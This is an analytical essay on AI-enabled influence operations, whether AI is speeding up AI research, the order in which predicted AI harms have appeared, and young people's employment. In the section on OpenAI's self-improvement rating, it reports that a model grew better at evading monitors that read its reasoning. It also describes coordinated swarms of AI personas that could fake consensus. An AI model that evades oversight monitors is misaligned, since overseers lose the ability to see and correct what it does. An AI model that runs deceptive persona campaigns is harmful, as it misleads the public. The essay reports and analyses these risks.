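On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, about two campaigns whose operators hid behind seemingly independent experts and journalists. In the first, Russian operatives ran the Social Research Center, which they presented as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that people in Latin America did genuine research for the centre, apparently without knowing who employed them. The operatives mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

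Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes one of the fakes. The operators claimed that in May they had posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools telling them to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose followers massacred Poles during the Second World War. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

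AI played a modest part in this operation. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, though they also used it for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. In the reports they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI does not accept their claims of success without other evidence.

In the second campaign, Iranian operators offered articles about the US-Iran conflict under the names of seven fake journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under these names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. Another was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review such posts before publication. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

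AI seems to have mattered more here. The operators used it to improve long English articles and write to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, thinks it made the work read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Skilled human writers could have done the same, but hiring seven of them would have cost more.

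A front organisation doesn't guarantee an audience. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the operation as elaborate but its audiences as relatively small.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he became OpenAI's principal investigator of influence operations. An operation scores higher as its material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

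| Category | How far the material gets | OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching real communities | Highest rating in May 2024; Iranian comments, 2026 |
| 3 | Real communities on several platforms | |
| 4 | Media outside social networks | Iranian articles, 2026 |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | Russian operation in Latin America, 2026 |
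| 6 | A change of policy or other concrete action, or a call for violence | |

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report was rated above Category 2. The Russian operation in Latin America was the first OpenAI rated Category 5. Newspaper coverage in two countries puts an operation in at least Category 4, and the Polish politician's reaction may help explain the higher rating.

The scale rates the whole operation, including forged emails and unwitting employees, so the rise from 2 to 5 does not measure AI's progress. OpenAI thought that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI. Operations could reach the top of the scale without language models. In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, and the committee's chair resigned after WikiLeaks published them, which would probably count as Category 6.

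The scale also measures how far an operation spreads, not whether people believe it. A politician who condemns a forgery can raise its score even if no one changes their mind about Ukraine. The scale is still useful for comparing cases. Across the 30 operations that OpenAI has exposed since 2024, those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

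### One site before and after it adopted AI

Takedown reports rarely allow a comparison of the same operation with and without AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a case that does, the website DCWeekly, which belonged to a Russian-backed network and posed as an American news outlet. Its operators had begun using AI to write articles a few months before BBC journalists and Clemson researchers exposed it in December 2023.

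The researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site began using AI. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the site's output doubled and that it covered a wider range of subjects, which may have made it look more like an ordinary newspaper. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

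This is some of the best evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, because it comes from a real operation rather than from volunteers imitating one. However, the study compared the site before and after it began using AI, with no similar site without AI for comparison, so extra money or staff received at the same time could explain some of the change. The survey also gave people the articles to read, whereas the site had to attract readers, so it doesn't show how many people the extra articles reached. Doubling the output would raise total readership by 50 per cent if each additional article found half as many readers as the old ones, but it might add almost nothing if the site had a fixed group of readers with a fixed amount of time.

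### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an important test because AI tools had become much better since 2024, while the government was doing less to counter foreign propaganda. The cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the State Department had cut the offices that shared information about such propaganda with companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, found that cooperation with state officials and industry had weakened before the vote.

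On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia and probably made with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims. This repetition may be more worrying than the video itself, because a voter who distrusts an anonymous video might believe the same accusation from a search assistant. It doesn't show that the operators planned for the tools to repeat the claims, since AI tools that search the web can pick up a false story simply because many pages discuss it.

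Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Most of that report concerns open advertising by campaigns, which also did not seem to sway voters. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about foreign operations, though experts told CNA that the damage might be deeper divisions and lost trust.

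A candidate's victory is weak evidence that a fake video had no effect, because the candidate might have won by more without it. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the video. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, also conclude that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remain open.

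### Whether few clicks mean little effect

Low engagement limits how much an operation can achieve by direct persuasion. Suppose 100 comments get 500 views each, all from different people. Even if one viewer in 100 changed their mind, a remarkable result for a comment, the operation would win over only 500 people. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that operations like those of May 2024 had "little effect on public opinion".

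Judging an operation by its direct audience is less reasonable when a few readers can pass the material on to many more. In late 2023 DCWeekly carried a false story that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought two yachts with American aid. Some members of Congress repeated it while debating further aid. A count of visits to the original article would have reflected almost none of this.

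Operators may also want attention more than belief. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses a Clemson study of invented stories about Zelenskyy from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The researchers followed the stories from social media into Google searches because they think the campaign mostly tries to change what people talk about. Searches are better evidence of interest than views, since people have to act to make them. But some people search for a story because they doubt it, so a search doesn't show that the story persuaded anyone.

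Loss of trust is even harder to assess. People might stop believing real videos after seeing many fake ones, even if no single fake fooled them. That is plausible, but trust in politics and the media also falls for many other reasons. Anyone who claims an operation reduced trust in this way should be able to say what evidence would count against the claim. One possible test would compare trust in genuine news between randomly chosen people who had seen a series of AI fakes and those who had not.

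### What the takedown reports miss

An AI company misses anyone who runs an open-weight model privately, and it may see only part of the operations it does catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

The operations that companies catch are probably less skilled than average. Suppose there are 80 clumsy operations and 20 skilled ones, and companies catch 75 per cent of the clumsy ones but only 10 per cent of the skilled ones. Their reports would then describe 60 clumsy operations and 2 skilled ones, so skilled operations would make up 3 per cent of the record instead of 20 per cent. Companies' choices about what to publish skew the record in the other direction. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable it found and are not typical.

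*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) gives a real example of these gaps. It reports that the operators' use of ChatGPT exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the operators had written their reports to their superiors without AI, outsiders might still not know who ran the campaigns. But a hidden operation that changed many people's opinions would probably leave some trace in polls or public debate, even if nobody knew who had run it. The missing cases are therefore more likely to be moderately successful operations than hugely successful ones.

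Developers can have interests in these cases too. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that accounts probably run from China had posted comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI called the debate legitimate and objected to the covert interference. But OpenAI depends on new data centres, and its critics lose some credibility if people associate their arguments with a foreign government. This is a good reason for outside researchers to see the evidence, though not a reason to reject the finding.

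### Distribution and trust

Many researchers think a shortage of text never held propagandists back. In NPR's report on the May 2024 takedowns, Nimmo argues that AI helps operators write more and translate better, but does not solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people in a way that seems credible. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, supports this view. It found that some AI-enabled campaigns relied on masses of low-quality content that got minimal visible engagement.

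In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner. The reports emphasised networks of accounts and paid influencers with existing followers, rather than AI-written text. If the reports are right, the campaign's success depended more on distribution than on AI-written text.

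This argument is persuasive for operations that only post on social media, but weaker when better writing helps an operation reach readers. The Iranian operators reached readers because editors accepted their articles, and editors would presumably have rejected bad English. Chatbots could weaken the argument further. If a chatbot repeats a false story, the operator reaches its users without building an audience, and benefits from whatever trust those users place in the chatbot. The Talarico video shows that this can happen, but not how often.

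#### Swarms of AI personas

The most serious challenge to the argument would come from AI agents that could earn trust themselves. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns about groups of AI personas that coordinate without constant human direction. Each persona could keep its own history and opinions, join an online community and adapt to the people in it. Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to spot because they posted the same text, which these personas would not need to do.

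The main danger, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, is a false impression that most people agree. Suppose 80 members of a 200-person discussion group support a proposal and 120 oppose it. If 100 AI personas join and support it, apparent support rises from 40 to 60 per cent, although no real person has changed their mind. Some members might then follow the apparent majority or stop arguing. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* also lists coordinated harassment and LLM grooming as possible harms.

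The article is a warning by specialists and contains no measurements of a swarm in action. The business that Anthropic exposed in 2025 already used some of the same techniques, with Claude choosing how more than 100 personas should behave. None of its content went viral, but this is only mild evidence against the warning, because a swarm that aims to look like ordinary neighbours doesn't need viral posts. It does need accounts that survive for months. Platforms can make such accounts harder to create and keep by checking identities or limiting new accounts, though this also burdens users who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

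Schroeder and colleagues would rather change incentives and rules than rely on companies to act voluntarily. They also want continuous monitoring for agreement that is statistically unlikely among independent people. Genuine movements can also produce sudden agreement, especially when supporters organise in private before they post. A platform that removed accounts on this evidence alone would sometimes silence real people, so it would need other signs that the accounts were fake.

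## AI begins to speed up AI research

Each predicted order places the other challenges before, during or after the point when AI speeds up its own development. Scott Alexander expects that point to come while the rest of the world has changed little, but on two of Forethought's three paths society changes a good deal first. The rise in AI hacking in autumn 2026 therefore supports one order over another only if we know whether AI research had already begun to speed up by then. Most measurements published by companies and outside evaluators in 2026 suggest some acceleration, but they differ widely on its size.

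### OpenAI's self-improvement rating

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level up, Critical, means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

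OpenAI says Astra is the first model rated High in self-improvement that it has released outside the company, but an internal model may have reached that rating earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol came out the same day with the same ratings as Astra in biology and cybersecurity, but OpenAI judged it below High in self-improvement. Hacking and AI research both require strong programming, so the two models may differ in how well they complete longer research projects.

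OpenAI's system card separates the tests used to assess the High level from others reported for information. Testing a model on its own can't fully determine whether it reaches that level, because the definition concerns how much researchers gain from the model.

A company that uses a model to do its research also has to notice when the model misbehaves. Mowshowitz reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He doubts that OpenAI's added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in the situations that matter most.

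### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published two accounts of how its own researchers use agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared in September and reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour the researchers worked.

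The second account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models. Monitoring a run mostly means noticing when something looks wrong, while code that serves a model has to work quickly and correctly inside a large existing system.

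A doubling in seven months is a big change, but the rates depend on how OpenAI judges success. For the September figures, it had an AI system classify each session and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. If the excluded sessions failed more often than the rest, the published rates are too high. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

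High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. As agents take over other tasks, OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to limit progress more.

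### METR's time horizons

The evaluator METR tests models on a fixed set of tasks, so its results don't depend on which tasks researchers choose to give them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how often each model succeeded. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails about half the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, and it may finish the others much faster than a person would.

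*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. For comparison, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

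The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the normal variation between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

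A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed that easier range by early 2025, so it can't explain why horizons have grown faster since.

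A more serious limitation is that METR can measure time horizons only on tasks with a clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, and companies can't easily train models to do it because there is no automatic way to check whether an evaluation is good.

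### Half of researchers' labour

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested using the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers as a trigger, which is easier to relate to research as a whole. OpenAI's 46 per cent measures something different, so it can't be compared directly with that threshold.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and hands an agent four tasks that would take three hours each. The agent completes 46 per cent of this work, which saves about five and a half hours. If the researcher spends half an hour on each task writing instructions and checking the result, the net saving is three and a half hours, or about 9 per cent of the week. The figures are invented, except for the 46 per cent, and the true saving could be much larger because agents also do many shorter tasks. But a success rate on tasks that people chose to hand over is weak evidence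 of how well agents would do the work they kept.

Running time, by contrast, overstates how much of the work agents do. If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI's agents would already have been doing 76 per cent of the work in August (3.1 out of 4.1). But some of those agent hours went on failed attempts, and some on work nobody would have paid a person to do.

OpenAI's definition of High may be closer to the trigger than either number. If every researcher has an assistant as productive as a person, AI does about half the work. However, the assistant in the definition is an engineer, so a model could reach High while people still did nearly all the work of deciding what to study.

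Automating half the labour also does not necessarily double the pace of research. A ten-week project might involve six weeks of work and four weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If AI instantly does half the work, the project takes seven weeks, which is 1.4 times as fast. To double the pace and finish in five weeks, AI would have to do five sixths of the work. Researchers could use the time they save to start other projects, but those projects need computing power too.

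The same reasoning applies within a researcher's own work. METR's Thomas Kwa considers the case where the non-coding parts of the job are a strict bottleneck. If those parts take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can at most double what the researcher finishes. An AI company may therefore write many times more code without making discoveries many times faster.

### Whether AI progress itself has sped up

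Because of these bottlenecks, the best evidence would be that the models themselves are improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem before answering, and they have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Companies could have achieved this through new training methods, without help from AI. The three measures also cover mostly mathematics and programming, and the fourth, an unusually constrained programming test, showed no acceleration.

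#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later tried to find out whether AI was the cause. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks.

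*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. The public part of the case depends heavily on benchmarks. If Anthropic trained its newer models harder on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, the index would rise faster than the models' general ability.

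Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when AI plausibly makes its models improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. In August Anthropic published a document saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and listed a higher figure as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

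By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The measurement is too uncertain for a figure like "twice" to do much to settle the dispute.

#### How much labour a speed-up implies

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. Labour is only one input to progress, alongside computing power for training runs and experiments.

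A simplified version of Cotra's model assumes, in line with Alexander's estimate, that better software accounts for half of progress, and that labour and experiments matter equally to software. The labour required, as a multiple of what people alone would supply, is then

(2 × overall speed-up − 1)².

The table applies this formula to METR's estimates, as though AI had caused all of the speed-up.

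| METR's estimate | Overall speed-up | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of its alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.4 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 | 3.2 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 7.8 times |
| Highest of its alternative analyses | 2.9 | 23 times |

If AI accounts for only 80 per cent of the main estimate, the multiple of labour required falls from about eight to about six. Cotra puts it at about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each new discovery takes more work.

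MacAskill and Moorhouse's trigger corresponds to roughly doubling the labour, if people spend all the time they save on the half that AI can't do. In this model, doubling the labour would speed up progress by only about 1.2 times. All but the lowest of the estimates in the table would therefore put Anthropic past the trigger, even though its progress may not have doubled.

This conclusion is uncertain, however, because a small error in the estimated speed-up produces a large error in the estimated labour. It is also hard to reconcile with the performance of agents at OpenAI, which fail more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Anthropic's internal models may be better, or its agents may add most of their value on short tasks. It seems at least as likely that the benchmarks overstate general progress.

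Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own uplift at about twelvefold. That agrees with the calculation, but people are poor judges of their own uplift. In May METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with few respondents and badly framed questions. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

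AI has probably begun to speed up AI research, at least at Anthropic and on well-defined tasks. Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. But the extrapolation holds only if AI's weak judgement does not become a bottleneck, and METR's tests give some reason to think it might.

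#### The pace of AI's effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and METR's results support this.

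Their main argument would hold even if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast. Suppose a company needs one year to develop a model and a hospital then needs four to reorganise its work around it. Halving the development time brings the benefit forward from five years to four and a half. The argument is weaker for harms that need little organisation. A hacker can start using a new agent the day it comes out, and attackers were misusing the free hacking program Artex within weeks. Faster AI research could therefore bring forward new attacks by more than the institutional changes that would help people withstand them.

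## How the observed order compares with the predicted ones

Which AI problem came first depends on which stage of arrival is being compared. The table gives the earliest well-supported date at each stage for the seven bodies of evidence. Some of these are publication dates, so the events themselves may be older. For example, OpenAI's researchers used AI before March 2026, but that is the earliest month for which the company has given a success rate on longer tasks.

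| Case | Shown in tests | Used in the world | Measurable harm | Institutions changing what they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological thresholds | May 2025: Anthropic cannot rule one out | December 2025: research with possible weapons uses | Not seen | May 2025: ASL-3 protections |
| Biological help for novices | May 2025 for written plans; not seen in the laboratory | Summer 2025: requests for recipes | Not seen | May 2025: planning trials contribute to ASL-3 |
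| Finding software flaws | 2024: DARPA's semifinal | November 2024: flaw in SQLite | Not seen | January 2026: curl ends its bug bounty |
| Break-ins by AI agents | August 2025: GPT-5 solves 27% of contest puzzles | August 2025: extortion campaign | August 2025: at least 17 victims | February 2026: OpenAI's first High rating |
| Persuasion experiments | 2024: belief in conspiracy theories falls by a fifth | 2026: AI texts from US campaigns | Not seen | April 2025: OpenAI stops tracking persuasion |
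| Influence operations | 2025: test of DCWeekly's articles | 2023: DCWeekly adopts AI | Not seen | Early 2024: US ruling on AI-voiced calls |
| Automated AI research | March 2025: one-hour time horizon | March 2026: 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | Not seen; speed-up estimated in October 2026 | July 2026: Anthropic's threshold for faster progress |

Companies strengthened their safeguards because of biological risks nine months before OpenAI first gave a model a High rating for hacking. In actual use, however, hacking came first. Criminals were stealing data with an AI agent by August 2025, while the recorded cases involving biology are still limited to requests and suspicious research, with no known attack.

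Break-ins are the only challenge with a date for measurable harm, and that date depends on a loose reading of "measurable", because nobody has published what the 17 victims lost. The rise in hacking in autumn 2026 was much bigger, but it is harder to say how much of it AI caused.

Propagandists were using AI more than a year before researchers tested whether it changed how persuasive a real operation's articles were. For persuasion in conversation, researchers ran tests about two years before real use appeared. OpenAI's response to persuasion was also unusual, because it relaxed its policy when it stopped tracking the risk.

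### Why the cases moved at different speeds

Fast checking is probably the main reason why AI progressed so quickly at finding software flaws, breaking into computer systems and doing the more routine parts of AI research. It helps developers train a model, and lets users leave an agent to work through its own mistakes. A hacker's agent gets an immediate result each time it tries a password, so it can try thousands. The team that tested novices in a laboratory spent more than a year and $1.9 million to get one uncertain result.

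Slattery gives a similar explanation in MIT Sloan's coverage of a survey of AI experts. Coding is among the areas where AI is improving fastest, and most modern infrastructure depends on software that attackers can reach. Biology experiments are slow and require physical work, and the laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI for that work.

The order in which harms appear also depends on how many people want to cause them. Suppose 100,000 people would hack for money if they could, and 100 would make a biological weapon. If AI raises the share who are capable from 1 to 2 per cent in both groups, it adds 1,000 hackers and one biological attacker. Only the hackers would show up in a year's statistics. Hacking also makes money, so a successful hacker has a reason to continue and other criminals have a reason to copy the method.

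Persuasion has had so little visible effect because campaigns and propagandists lack an audience. The factors above don't explain it, since surveys are quick, persuasion needs no laboratory, and plenty of people want to win elections. In one trial, fewer than 1 per cent of the people who saw an advertisement for a political chatbot had a real conversation with it. Hackers, by contrast, don't need their victims' attention and usually try to avoid it.

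It is much harder to tell how much safeguards have limited use. Developers guard biology more strictly than most subjects, and there have been no known AI-assisted biological attacks, but the difficulty of laboratory work would also explain that. Hackers have avoided the safeguards on closed models by using downloadable ones, including some that were already old.

Downloadable models may eventually help distinguish between the two explanations. If they trail in biology by the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured in hacking, then by about March or April 2027 one would match the model that Anthropic judged in September 2026 to meet CB-1. A rise in serious attempts after that would suggest that safeguards had been preventing many of them. If there were no rise, a lack of laboratory skill or of willing attackers would look more important, although it might take years to tell.

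### How the record favours some dangers

A developer can declare a threshold reached only if it has set one. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for persuasion, so the company could not declare one reached in 2026 when AI models out-argued champion debaters in written conversations. The biological declarations came early partly because AI companies had decided early on to test their models on biology.

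Precaution also leads developers to declare dangers earlier, especially when the ability is hard to measure. Suppose models improve by 2.5 points a month on the same imaginary test, where the threshold is 60. If the test is accurate to within 15 points, the developer can no longer rule out a crossing once a model scores 45, six months before it happens. If the test is accurate to within 5 points, the developer can rule one out until two months before. Two abilities that crossed their thresholds on the same day would then be declared four months apart, starting with the one that is harder to measure. This could explain some of biology's lead over hacking, since developers can test an exploit directly but have to infer whether a novice could make a weapon.

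How soon use and harm become known depends largely on whether anyone has to report them. Japanese companies must tell a regulator about a data breach within days, so a surge in breaches becomes visible within weeks. Voters don't have to report misleading conversations with chatbots, and few would know they had had one. Even where reporting exists, it can be slow. Australia's government, for example, learned of the breach of its Medicare portal about three months late. Later investigations could therefore fill some of the blanks in the table with dates from 2025 or 2026.

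### What a quiet year and a half can show

Of the important predicted harms that have not yet been observed, biological attacks using AI have gone the longest without a known case. Anthropic activated its stronger protections in May 2025, and no such attack has become publicly known in the about year and a half since.

If attacks happened at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years would be e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a quiet period, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for the rate:

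λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T.

With T = 1.5 years, the upper limit is two attacks a year. The true rate is almost certainly much lower, since serious biological attacks were very rare before AI, but the quiet period alone is too short to show that. It would take 30 years without an attack to lower the limit to one attack a decade.

Even this calculation is too favourable in two ways. It assumes that the public would hear of every attack. If only half became known, the ceiling would double to four a year. It also assumes a constant rate, though the models of May 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026. If the danger began with the model Anthropic assessed in September 2026, only three months without a known attack count as evidence, and the ceiling is about 12 a year.

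The absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe so far is consistent with expert forecasts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers assessed 24 AI risks. They gave a 12 per cent chance that AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Spread evenly over the four and a half years from July 2026, that is a little under 3 per cent a year, or about a 96 per cent chance of no catastrophe in any year and a half. A quiet period of that length is therefore almost as likely under the experts' forecast as under a forecast of zero risk.

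This is also why counting incidents cannot show how rare catastrophes compare with frequent small harms. If AI caused 10,000 break-ins a year that cost $1 million each, and also created a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the expected loss from each would be $10 billion a year. After five years there would have been 50,000 break-ins and, with a probability of 99.5 per cent, no pandemic. The count would then leave out the pandemic risk, which is half of the expected loss.

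Martin, who ranked the military technologies that AI could improve, avoids this mistake by giving each scenario separate scores from 1 to 10 for how likely it is and for how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe. Martin admits that the scores come from intuition, but separating them is sensible. By OpenAI's definition of severe harm, none of the seven dangers has arrived. The $6.3 billion stolen from Binance would fall far short of the hundreds of billions required, even if AI were responsible for all of it.

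### The disagreement over young people's jobs

Unlike in biology, there is plenty of data on employment, and the difficulty is finding the cause of a change. Payroll firms and statistical agencies count jobs continually, so they can detect quite small changes, but their counts also reflect interest rates, tariffs and the end of the pandemic.

The strongest evidence of an effect comes from the United States. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records to compare people aged 22 to 25 in different occupations. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. That leaves young people's employment in the exposed occupations about 19 per cent below where it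 would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the falls in employment mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. The pattern remained when they excluded technology firms and allowed for interest rates and remote work, so these factors are less likely to explain it.

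However, they avoid saying that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they take education into account, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January that the pattern in an earlier version of the study was probably not an effect of AI. The gap has widened since, which gives the Stanford researchers some support but doesn't answer the objection, because a cause other than AI could also have continued.

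The French evidence is similar for hiring but not for employment. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 between November 2022 and March 2026 at 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed.

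But permanent contracts were also ending less often, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least. A highly exposed occupation that used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a year would now have 72 hires and 77 departures, a net loss of five jobs. People looking for a first job would struggle in such a market, although those already employed would be fairly secure. Firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

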